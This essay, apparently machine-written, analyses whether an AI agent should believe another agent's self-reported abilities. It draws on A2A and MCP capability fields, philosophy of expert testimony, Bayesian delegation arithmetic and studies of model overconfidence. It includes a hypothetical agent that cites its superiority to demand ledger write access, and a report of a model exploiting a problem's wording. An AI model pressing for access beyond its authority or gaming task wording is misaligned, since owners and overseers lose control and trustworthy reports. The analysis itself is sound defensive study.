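# Should a less capable AI believe a more capable one's claims about its own abilities?

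## What exactly is being claimed, and what would it mean to defer?

An AI agent combines a language model with a scaffold, which is the tools, prompts and control code that let the model carry out a task over many steps. Agents have begun to hand parts of their work to other agents, which may be built by other companies on different models. Each agent sees only the other's messages, not its weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output), training data or test results. If one claims to be far more capable, the other has little evidence beyond that claim.

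A self-report is any statement a system makes about what it can or cannot do. Here the counterpart is the agent that makes the self-report, and the weaker system is the agent that hears it, though it may turn out not to be weaker. If the weaker system accepts a false self-report, it may give work, information or control to a counterpart that cannot do what it promised, and if it dismisses a true one, it goes without help it could have used.

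### How agents describe themselves to each other now

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open standard that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, reports in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that more than 150 organisations back it. The foundation also says A2A already runs in supply chains, financial services and phones, where Huawei's assistant Celia uses it to pass long tasks to agents inside apps. However, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains on the open internet and collected only 310 public agent cards, the files in which A2A agents advertise themselves. The scan probably missed agents that companies reach through private registries or fixed settings.

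An agent card is a short structured document at a standard address on the provider's domain. Other agents read it and delegate "without manual intervention" (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). They learn little else about the agent behind it, because the protocol treats that agent as opaque and gives callers no view of its tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

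Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, eight of them required. One required field is called "capabilities", but it covers technical features such as whether the agent can stream its output, while abilities in the ordinary sense go under "skills". Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference to this version, describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", but there is no field for how likely. A provider can write "99% accurate" in the description, but it is treated like any other text there. Yet a routing agent uses the skills list to decide where to send work, and Ghumare calls the sample requests in it "closer to product copy than to documentation".

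Providers may also sign their cards cryptographically. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. As Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out, a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about what the agent does. Signing is also optional, which is why *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal infrastructure for AI agents, describes the resulting assurance as a baseline rather than a guarantee.

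The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, does a similar job for tools that a language model can call, such as a database search. A tool may itself use another AI system. In the current MCP specification, a tool has a name, a description and an input schema, and optionally a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations. None of these fields is for a success rate. The output schema constrains only the form of a result. If a weather tool must return the temperature as a number, 22.5 passes the check whatever the actual temperature is.

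The annotations come closest to a statement about quality, but they concern risk. Four yes-or-no hints cover whether the tool changes anything, whether the change destroys data, whether a caller can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A blog post on the annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recounts that the protocol's co-creator, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. According to the post, a display title is harmless even from an untrusted server, but a hint that a tool only reads data helps a client only if the hint is true. A success rate would also help only if it were true, and adding a standard field for it would not give clients any new reason to believe it.

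Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, finds the same gap in A2A cards, MCP tools and ordinary function calling. All three describe how to invoke a skill but omit how often it works, under what conditions it stops working, what evidence supports the claim and when that evidence goes out of date. Mittal imagines a planning agent that delegates part of a contract review, a summary of the clauses that determine which party covers the other's losses. The second agent runs on a smaller model, writes fluent legal prose and mixes up the parties. An A2A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, but the agent doing the work reports that status itself, so this task would be marked completed with no error message.

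Several groups are trying to supply what is missing. Google's newer discovery standard, as described in Help Net Security's *Google's open standard for AI agents to discover and verify tools* (2026), lets an agent confirm a publisher's identity before it connects, which again confirms who is making a claim. Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A AIP*, proposes a trust score whose inputs the agent cannot report about itself. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which does not have the status of a standard, and a composite score is different from a success rate on a particular job. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) mentions a registry, AgentHub, that ties capability claims to evidence an auditor can inspect. It adds that existing manifests still have no field for stating which uses of an agent are supported by evidence and which are not.

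### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a planning agent needs a company's accounts reconciled, which means matching each ledger entry with a line on the bank statement and explaining any differences. It finds another agent in a registry. That agent could make five kinds of claims about itself, and the evidence that would support them varies a lot from one kind to another.

"I am a far more capable system than you" is a claim of general superiority. To support it, one would want results for both systems on a broad sample of tasks that the counterpart did not choose. Such results are rarely available, and they would only partly settle the planner's problem, because a system can be better on average and still be worse at reconciling accounts. *Trusting Trust* makes a related point about coding agents, that one may have strong evidence that an agent works well as a programmer's assistant but none about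 how much damage its failures do once they spread through other software.

A claim of reliability on a named task is narrower and more useful to the planner. Reliability means the probability that the system's result on that kind of task is correct, so the natural evidence is a count of right and wrong results on reconciliations with known answers. The count has to be recent and come from the same model in the same scaffold, since a provider can swap the model without changing the advertisement. Mittal sketches what a well-formed claim might look like: reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark of stated size and date, falling for inputs beyond roughly eight thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), for a stated version of the system, valid for thirty days. Test results could show that such a claim is false, which they could hardly do for a claim as vague as "excellent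 at accounting."

The counterpart might instead cite a past achievement, such as reconciling a large retailer's books last month. To check this, the planner would need the finished work or confirmation from the retailer. It would also need to find out whether the counterpart is the same system that did the job, and how many other jobs went wrong. One success shows that success was possible, but it is only weak evidence of the success rate, and weaker still if the counterpart picked the example from a hundred attempts.

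Claims of power to harm or reward the listener, such as "I can have your access revoked" or "I can send you a great deal of work", are about permissions, contracts and control of resources. A simple billing script may be able to cut the planner off even though a model that is brilliant at mathematics may not. The relevant evidence is therefore a record of who holds which permissions, which the planner's operator may be able to look up, or a past occasion when the counterpart used the power. High test scores are almost irrelevant. Whether the counterpart would use the power is a separate question.

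The last type is a claim of inability, such as "I cannot change entries in your ledger." Such claims can sound modest and are often useful. Mittal counts an agent's refusal of a task it cannot do as honest behaviour that helps the caller. But they can also make a listener less cautious. A single altered entry would refute the claim, while a hundred failures to alter one support it only to the extent that the counterpart was trying and had its usual tools. The inability may also come from the scaffold and disappear when someone adds a tool.

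### The answer, the self-report and the instruction

Suppose the counterpart writes, "I am far more capable than you, so accept this balance and give me write access to the ledger." The planner has to decide whether to believe the balance, whether to believe that the counterpart is far more capable, and whether to grant the access.

The planner can sometimes settle the balance without judging how reliable the counterpart is. If the counterpart traces a discrepancy to an invoice that somebody entered twice, the planner can look for the two entries. Where it cannot check, it has to rely on its opinion of the counterpart's reliability, but even a counterpart that truthfully reports being right 92% of the time will be wrong in eight cases out of a hundred. Conversely, the planner can believe an answer without believing the self-report, because a system may be good at accounts and bad at judging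 how good it is. Mittal calls a fluent wrong answer given with no sign of doubt "confident-wrong" and says it need not involve deceit, because the agent may be faithfully reporting a mistaken belief.

Write access is a matter of authority. The company owns the ledger and decides who may alter it, and a counterpart does not gain that right by being more capable. People often take direction from employers and clients who could not do the work themselves, and a planner may likewise be obliged to obey an operator much less skilled at accounting than it is. Some of the protocols' own rules also separate authority from ability. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and makes no exception for tools from more capable systems. Superior ability may be a reason to take a system's advice seriously, but it does not give the system authority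 to issue orders.

Deferring and contesting are answers to the middle question, whether to believe the self-report. To defer is to believe the counterpart's claim because the counterpart made it. A planner that concludes from good test results that the counterpart is reliable has not deferred, because its belief rests on the results. To contest is to withhold acceptance and ask for evidence, or to give reasons for disbelief. A planner can contest a claim that it thinks is probably true, for instance when a mistake would have serious consequences and the claim is easy to test.

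Suspending judgement means that the planner keeps the estimate of the counterpart it had before the claim and acts on that. It could still delegate to the counterpart, for example if nearly every agent in the registry were good at reconciliations.

### The planning agent's numbers

Suppose 20% of counterparts are able, and that able counterparts get 92% of reconciliations right while the others get 55%. A correct result gains the planner 10. A wrong result that it fails to detect loses 30, because false accounts spoil later decisions. If the planner does the work itself, it gains 2, a small but safe return after accounting for its time and errors. Mittal stipulated the two success rates for a simulation, and none of these figures is a measurement.

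Suppose the planner has no means of spotting a wrong reconciliation. If r is the counterpart's reliability, delegating is then worth on average

10r − 30(1 − r) = 40r − 30.

| Choice | Chance of a correct result | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate to an able counterpart | 0.92 | 6.8 |
| Delegate to one that is not able | 0.55 | −8.0 |
| Delegate to one at random | 0.624 | −5.04 |
| Do the work itself | (included in the value) | 2 |

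Delegating beats doing the work alone only when 40r − 30 is greater than 2, which means r must be above 0.8. The counterpart's reliability is 0.92 if it is able and 0.55 if it is not, so the planner's expected r reaches 0.8 when the probability that the counterpart is able is about 68%. The required probability is this high because hiring a counterpart that is not able leaves the planner 10 worse off than doing the job itself, while turning away an able one gives up only 4.8.

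A planner that suspends judgement keeps its estimate that the counterpart is able at 20%, does its own reconciliation and collects 2. One that defers treats the counterpart as able and delegates, which brings 6.8 if the claim is true and −8 if it is false. One that contests looks for evidence that would raise its estimate from 20% to above 68%. How much the claim alone can raise the estimate, if at all, depends on how much more often able counterparts make it than others do.

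### Calibration and discrimination

The planner cannot use a counterpart's overall figure of 92% for reconciliations to identify the eight in a hundred that will be wrong. Some systems therefore attach a confidence to each result, and these confidences can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated system is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, half the time when it states 50%, and so on. Discrimination is how well the stated confidences separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

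A system can have good calibration without a high AUROC, or the reverse. A counterpart that is right on 55% of reconciliations and states 55% confidence every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. The planner learns that the counterpart falls short of 0.8 and does the work itself, but it could never use these confidences to pick out the good results. Another counterpart with the same success rate might state 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is very poor, but its AUROC is 1. A planner that knew this pattern could keep every result marked 99%, redo the others itself, and average 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.4 per task, nearly what an able counterpart would bring. To learn the pattern, though, the planner would need a record of past results with the right answers. When it first works with the counterpart, it has only the two confidence levels, both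 of which look like near certainty.

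## Does being less capable give a reason to believe the other's account of itself?

Philosophers have long argued about when a layperson should believe an expert, and much of what they say also applies to AI systems. Their best arguments for deference concern experts whom the layperson has already identified. On first contact, the planner knows little about the counterpart and has not yet identified it as an expert. The planner may know a good deal about its own mistakes, but even if it often gets reconciliations wrong, these arguments do not yet support believing the counterpart's claim to get nearly all of them right.

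### Why a worse judge does well to defer

Suppose two systems check payments for duplicates. The stronger one judges 90% of payments correctly and the weaker one 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 payments, on average, both judge 63 correctly, only the stronger is right on 27, only the weaker on 7, and neither on 3. If the weaker system always adopts the stronger one's answer, it goes from 70 correct answers to 90. If it keeps its own answer in a random quarter of their disagreements, it gets 85.

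The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the general form of this argument, which *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) calls the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines someone who makes up their own mind first and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight. Their error rate falls to the authority's when they side with it, but is as high as before when they overrule it, so they would do best to let the authority's judgement replace their own every time. Lackey recounts an experiment that supporters of the argument cite. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People trying to predict the next flash tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats guess green every time and are right 75% of the time.

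Linda Zagzebski turned Raz's idea into a theory of authority over belief. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarises its pre-emption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. I may still remember those other reasons, but I no longer weigh them against the authority's word, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being in a hurry. Someone has this authority for me if I judge, thinking as carefully as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working it out myself. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so an AI system could qualify too.

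Lackey rejects this. She thinks of experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else one knows. She objects that a cult member can sincerely judge that the cult's teachings will survive reflection better than her own ideas, especially if the cult has shaped how she reflects, and Zagzebski's theory would then make her beliefs rational. Lackey also imagines a churchgoer who regards his pastor as a moral authority and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all the churchgoer's other evidence, he has nothing left with which to reject it. *Preemptive Authority* defends pre-emption against the second objection. It argues that some outrageous-sounding expert judgements are true, so sounding outrageous is not in itself a reason to reject one, and that the pre-emption view still gives grounds for rejecting some of the false ones.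 *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* opposes any general policy, whether it is always to replace one's own reasons with the authority's or always to add the authority's to them.

The payments example suggests that Raz's argument counts only against weighing evidence badly. When the two systems disagree, the stronger is right 27 times out of 34. A weaker system that knew this, and had nothing else to go on, would always side with the stronger one and get the same 90 that pre-emption gives. If it could also recognise two of the seven payments that it alone gets right, perhaps because the bank has confirmed that they were separate, it would get 92. Raz's own version assumes that no other relevant information is available. Grundmann defends pre-emption in *Experts* by arguing that once a layperson knows an expert has more evidence and reasons better, he also has reason to expect his own thinking to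 lead him astray. That is a good reply when the layperson's reasons are hunches about the expert's subject, but not when he has evidence like the bank's confirmation.

### Claims about oneself

Both sides of this dispute assume that the listener has already found a better judge, but the planner has only met a counterpart that claims to be one. If it believes the claim because the counterpart is more capable, it is assuming what it was trying to find out. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the difficulty to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Asking the doctor will not settle it because, as Grundmann points out, false experts and overconfident people would also say that they are experts.

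If the planner knows it is worse at reconciling accounts than 90% of the agents in a registry, it can infer that an agent picked at random has a 90% chance of being better. But this inference rests on the ranking rather than on the agent's claims, and it supports only a weak conclusion. The agent could be better than the planner and still be right just 55% of the time, far below the 80% the planner needs for delegation to be worthwhile. Goldman similarly argues that a person who holds slightly fewer false beliefs than a badly misinformed majority is not an expert, because expertise also requires a substantial body of true beliefs.

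A counterpart that is excellent at reconciliations may still be a poor judge of how good it is. Lackey describes a modest doctor who doubts her own diagnoses too much to believe them, although the diagnoses she gives her patients are very reliable. It is at least as easy to imagine a good accountant who thinks he is superb. Expertise is also limited to particular subjects. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts judge questions outside their field, usually unreliably. Estimating one's own success rate is a different task from matching ledger entries, and a system could have had a lot of practice at one and very little at the other. How well AI systems estimate their success rates has to be measured. The claim to be "far more capable than you" is even harder to get right, because it also requires an accurate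 estimate of the planner's ability, and the counterpart may never have seen the planner's work.

A more capable AI may also be better at making a false claim convincing. Goldman allows that a novice watching two experts argue can treat it as a sign of expertise if one answers every objection and the other cannot. He is more cautious about quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without having the knowledge. Grundmann doubts that performance in debate carries any substantial weight, since a quack may do as well as a competent expert or better. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

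A polished description of the counterpart's accounting skills is therefore mostly evidence to the planner that the counterpart writes well. A stronger language model can produce such a description whether or not it can reconcile a ledger, and it can anticipate the objections a weaker system is likely to raise. The greater the difference in ability between the two systems, the less the planner learns from looking for flaws in the description and finding none. A large gap thus makes a false claim harder for the planner to catch, even though the gap seemed at first to be a reason to believe the counterpart.

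### What a bare claim is worth

Perhaps the planner does not need evidence that the counterpart is reliable. Philosophers disagree about this for testimony in general. Reductionists hold that a listener needs a positive reason to accept what a speaker says, such as evidence that the speaker is reliable. Anti-reductionists deny this. Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that a person may accept any intelligible statement that a speaker presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let others influence us even when we know nothing about their reliability. Zagzebski roughly agrees with them, and compares the right attitude to "Innocent until proven guilty". She thinks another person's belief always gives me some reason to share it, though other evidence can defeat that reason, perhaps easily.

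So an anti-reductionist could say that the counterpart's claim gives the planner an initial reason to believe it, but that reason may not last long. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a voice describe the passing traffic. He may well be entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Default trust also cannot help the planner choose between speakers who contradict each other. If two agents in the registry each claim to be the best at reconciliations, the planner has the same initial reason to believe both, and at least one of them is wrong.

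Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far the claim should move the planner. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 are another way of stating the planner's starting estimate of 20%, and the rule is

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio.

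Suppose 20 out of 100 counterparts are able, and 90% of the able ones claim to be able, as do 60% of the others. Then 18 able counterparts and 48 others make the claim, so 18 of the 66 claims are true. Hearing the claim therefore raises the probability that a counterpart is able from 20% to 27%, because able counterparts are 1.5 times as likely to make it (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6).

| Able counterparts that claim ability | Others that claim it | True claims among all claims | Planner's belief after the claim | Average value of delegating |
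|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 18 of 66 | 27% | −4.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 20 of 100 | 20% | −5.0 |
| 90% | 5% | 18 of 22 | 82% | 4.1 |

If every counterpart claims it can do the job, whether or not it can, the claim carries no information and the planner's estimate doesn't change. If only one in twenty of those that can't do the job claims it can, the claim is strong evidence, and delegating becomes worth more than the 2 the planner earns by doing the job itself. The claim alone raises the planner's estimate above the 68% needed to delegate only when fewer than about 11% of the counterparts that can't do the job make it.

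An agent's silence is also evidence about its ability. In the first row of the table, only 2 of the 34 counterparts that make no claim have the skill, so an agent that does not claim the skill has about a 6% chance of having it.

The planner's own capability doesn't enter this calculation, so being less capable gives it no extra reason to believe the counterpart's claim. It does give the planner more reason to delegate, because a worse planner has less to lose by doing so. Suppose the job has to be done and the planner would lose 5 on average by doing it. It should then delegate even if it thinks there is only a 27% chance that the counterpart is able, since delegating would lose only 4 on average.

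For this purpose, the old dispute about testimony is about what rate of false claims to assume before there is any evidence about it. Trusting by default means assuming that the rate is low. That is often sensible for everyday remarks between people, and Goldman suggests that children may even have evidence that the rate is low, because the first things they hear adults talk about are mostly things both of them can see. The planner cannot see the counterpart's accounting skill directly. It also knows that the counterpart might get work by claiming to have that skill, and that a provider can write the text on an agent card with almost no effort.

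### Where else the planner could look

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two rival experts: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. The planner could in principle use any of these to decide whether to believe a counterpart, but most are scarce.

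A counterpart can produce as many arguments as anyone wants to read. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice is in no position to tell whether it is true, and "exoteric" if the novice can tell. An argument about a particular balance can include exoteric steps, such as pointing out a duplicated invoice, which the planner can check. An argument that the counterpart is good at accounts in general would have to appeal to its past results or to how it works inside, and the planner can't see either.

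Other agents may also be willing to vouch for the counterpart. How much that adds depends on whether they would notice if the counterpart were not able, as Goldman shows with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the counterpart's claim and Y is a second agent's endorsement of it, the likelihood ratio for the two together is

[P(X | able) × P(Y | X, able)] / [P(X | not able) × P(Y | X, not able)],

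where P(Y | X, able) is the probability that the second agent endorses the claim when the counterpart has made it and is able. A second agent that endorses 80% of all such claims, true or false, contributes 0.8 to the top and 0.8 to the bottom, and these cancel. The ratio stays at 1.5, and a thousand more agents that merely copy the endorsement would leave it there. If the second agent instead endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the ratio rises to 6 and the planner's estimate to 60%, which is still short of 68%. Agents that run on the same underlying model, or read the same agent card, may well repeat each other's errors, so the planner should not count them as separate witnesses without a reason.

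Credentials for agents so far give little evidence of ability, because the signature on a card identifies only its publisher. A signed test result from an independent body would be much stronger evidence, if the planner knew which bodies to trust.

Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A provider paid for each job has an obvious interest in describing its agent favourably. But if every provider in the registry is paid this way, the planner learns to discount all their claims and still cannot tell which agents are able. Finding no sign of bias would not help much either, because non-experts can also be honest and impartial, as Grundmann notes.

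That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. A novice can judge them because a claim that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. Most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse on a given date a century from now, but anyone in the right place on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose an engine fault can tell whether the engine starts after the repair. The planner can check a reconciliation in the same way if the truth comes out afterwards, for instance when an auditor goes through the accounts. On first contact, though, it has no past results of its own by which to judge the other AI.

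### Whether a novice can use such evidence

Levy agrees that people use Goldman's criteria and that the criteria are the right ones, but he thinks using them well in a real dispute requires the expertise that the novice lacks. Judging whether ten scientists who agree reached their views independently requires knowing how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other, which varies by field. Judging whether money has corrupted someone's research requires comparing its influence with the pressures on everyone else in the field. Even a simple record can mislead. If new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the car needed them.

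According to Levy, people in practice extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates, and by the same reasoning someone who trusts a different institution will trust different people. Neither can use the criteria to check whether they trusted the right institution to begin with. A reviewer suggested to Levy that genuine experts can be recognised by long chains of training and citation. He answers that sophisticated imitators will claim the same chains and blame gatekeeping for any gaps.

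Grundmann is more hopeful. He also finds fault with most of the usual signs of expertise, but he thinks laypeople can treat membership of the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise and go by what most of its members agree on. This works because science, when it functions properly, selects people for training and talent and makes them compete openly. Laypeople should withdraw their trust when they learn it has stopped doing so. A registry that admits any agent with a valid card does not select its members this way, so being listed in one is not a comparable sign of expertise.

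Levy's examples are mostly long public quarrels, such as those over climate change and pandemic lockdowns, in which the two sides dispute the track records themselves. He accepts that track records work where anyone can see the outcome, and adds that such disputes do not last, because people have already used the records to settle them. Few people have yet had the chance to do that with AI agents, so his objection has less force against a simple count of right and wrong answers than against reputation, consensus or debate. It still has some force, because if the planner scores a counterpart against last year's audited accounts, it is trusting the auditor, and any mistakes in the accounts could lead it to mark correct answers as wrong. Levy proposes building institutions that make the visible signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, as trade associations and regulators once did for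 buyers who could no longer rely on knowing the seller.

Track records can mislead even when they are public and entirely accurate. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a community of inquirers trying to work out how biased a coin is. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every inquirer tosses the coin once and updates its opinion, some more accurately than others, and also listens to the inquirers with the best records at predicting the tosses. Some listen only to the top 5%, others to up to the top half. The community ends up less accurate than one in which everybody relies on their own tosses, and prestige becomes a much worse guide to who is right.

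According to Huang, some inquirers do well early on by luck. The rest move towards their opinions, and once everyone thinks nearly the same thing, nobody can use the records to tell good inquirers from bad ones. Accuracy improves greatly when the inquirers wait for 50 tosses before listening to anybody, and improves less when half of them choose at random whom to listen to. Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman reached a more hopeful result with a similar model, in which unreliable inquirers gradually learn to consult reliable ones. Huang thinks the results differ partly because Bruner and Holman's inquirers learn slowly, which leaves a long period of exploration before anyone's influence is fixed, and partly because those inquirers see results only from the peers they consult.

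When a planner privately scores one counterpart against known answers, the scoring does not change what the counterpart believes, so the planner is not in Huang's situation. Luck can still mislead it. Out of 100 counterparts, about 16 of the 20 able ones will get their first three reconciliations right, but so will about 13 of the other 80, which have a 55% chance of getting each one right (0.55³ is about 0.17). Nearly half of the counterparts with perfect records after three jobs are therefore not able. A registry in which agents choose partners by public ratings and also adopt their partners' opinions is more like Huang's community, and an early run of luck there could do lasting damage.

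### When the counterpart is known to be better

Suppose the planner has a long record from a source it has good reason to trust, and the record shows that this version of the counterpart gets 92% of reconciliations right. The circularity is gone, and the counterpart's own claim adds nothing to the record. Delegating is worth 6.8 on average, and Raz's argument applies in full to the balances the counterpart reports. If the planner has only a vague feeling that a balance looks wrong, it should accept the counterpart's figure.

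Pre-emption and total evidence still lead to different decisions when the planner has better evidence than a feeling. Suppose some feature of a reconciliation, such as an unusually large entry marked "miscellaneous", appears three times as often in wrong results as in right ones. When the planner sees this warning sign, the odds that the result is correct fall from 11.5 (92 to 8) to about 3.8. That is a probability of 79%, just under the 80% threshold below which the planner does better to redo the job. Under strict pre-emption, the planner would ignore the sign as one of its own inferior reasons and accept the result, which is slightly worse on average than redoing the job. Lackey's view lets the planner use the sign, which is the better policy in this case. However, the planner needs to know how often the sign appears in right and wrong results, and a weaker system that overrates its own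 warning signs will again overrule a better judge for no good reason.

The counterpart's good record on reconciliations gives the planner reason to defer to it about reconciliations, but much less reason to believe a new claim it makes about itself, such as "I can also prepare your tax return" or "I am certain about this one". To judge those claims, the planner needs to know how often the counterpart's statements about itself have turned out to be true, which it can learn only by keeping a separate count. The planner would note each job the counterpart said it could do, then check whether the counterpart did it.

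## How accurate are AI systems' reports of their own abilities?

Researchers have recently begun to measure how accurately AI systems predict their own performance. They ask a model how likely it is to complete a task, have it attempt the task, and compare its forecasts with the results over dozens or hundreds of tasks. These experiments provide evidence about claims that a model is reliable at a specific kind of task. Most use programming tasks, because automatic tests can show whether the code works.

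### Forecasts made before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for the percentage chance that it would solve each task, telling it not to solve the task yet and warning that a failure after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the same task separately. Every model forecast more successes than it achieved, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't (AUROC above 0.5).

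Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning, the hidden working that newer models do before they answer. Otherwise, a model could have solved the whole task before forecasting the result. The experiment therefore does not show how well a reasoning model forecasts when it can reason first.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a choice instead of a percentage. For each query, the model chooses whether to solve the problem itself or delegate it. Every model kept more queries than it went on to answer correctly, and some kept nearly all of them. When a model keeps nearly every query, its claim that it can do a job gives a planner very little information, because it would make the same claim about almost any job.

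GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra is the newest model in any of these experiments. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested it on research mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and to give a probability for each. It then worked on them for almost three weeks, with access to the literature and to other copies of itself as reviewers. Lean, a formal proof checker, verified the solutions. Khaitan and colleagues dropped eight problems that somebody had already solved, three that were not clear true-or-false questions, and two that the model had answered only by exploiting a condition missing from the wording.

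On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 62%, which would mean about 54 solutions. It found nine.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score, one way to score such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

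Both findings need some caution. The model picked its own problems, and anyone who picks the options they rate highest will tend to pick ones they have overrated, so this selection may explain part of the gap. The AUROC rests on nine successes, five of them from two groups of linked problems. The errors Khaitan and colleagues describe are still informative. The model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a problem that it reduced to some inequalities it then could not prove.

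### Forecasts made during and after the work

Working on a task did not reliably help models judge their chances of completing it, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues had expected. They used about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs a real software project over many steps, and had the agent estimate its chance of eventual success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so they got better at telling the two apart at first, but ended up worse at it than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling the tasks apart, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

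Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about a hundred lines across four files. One agent wrote the repair, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. The second agent could read files but not run code. Depending on the condition, it saw the task alone, part of the first agent's work, or the finished repair.

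After seeing the finished repair, the assessors predicted success 73% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The assessors were also poor at telling successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. They did slightly better when they had seen only the task (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64). With 100 tasks the margins of error are wide, and none of the three AUROC differences is statistically significant on its own, but all are in the same direction.

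Kaddour and colleagues suggest that assessors who see a finished repair pay more attention to how plausible it looks and less to how hard the task is. In one case where the repair failed, an assessor that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting that the agent had no way to look up. An assessor that saw the finished code found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance.

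The estimates made partway through fell, unlike those of the Sonnet models. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. Confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed, so the drop does not seem to show that the system noticed it was in trouble. The two experiments' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate assessor and told it to look for signs of confusion. In either case, a counterpart's progress reports would be a poor guide to whether it is about to fail.

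### Asking the assessor to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the assessor to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps in the finished repair before estimating its chance of success, instead of asking whether the repair was correct.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate after ordinary review | Estimate after bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
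| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The bug search reduced overconfidence in all three models. The assessor may have found real faults, in which case its confidence should drop more for bad repairs than for good ones. Or the instruction might have lowered its confidence in every repair, regardless of quality. When most repairs fail, a general drop brings average confidence closer to the actual success rate even if the assessor has learned nothing about any particular repair.

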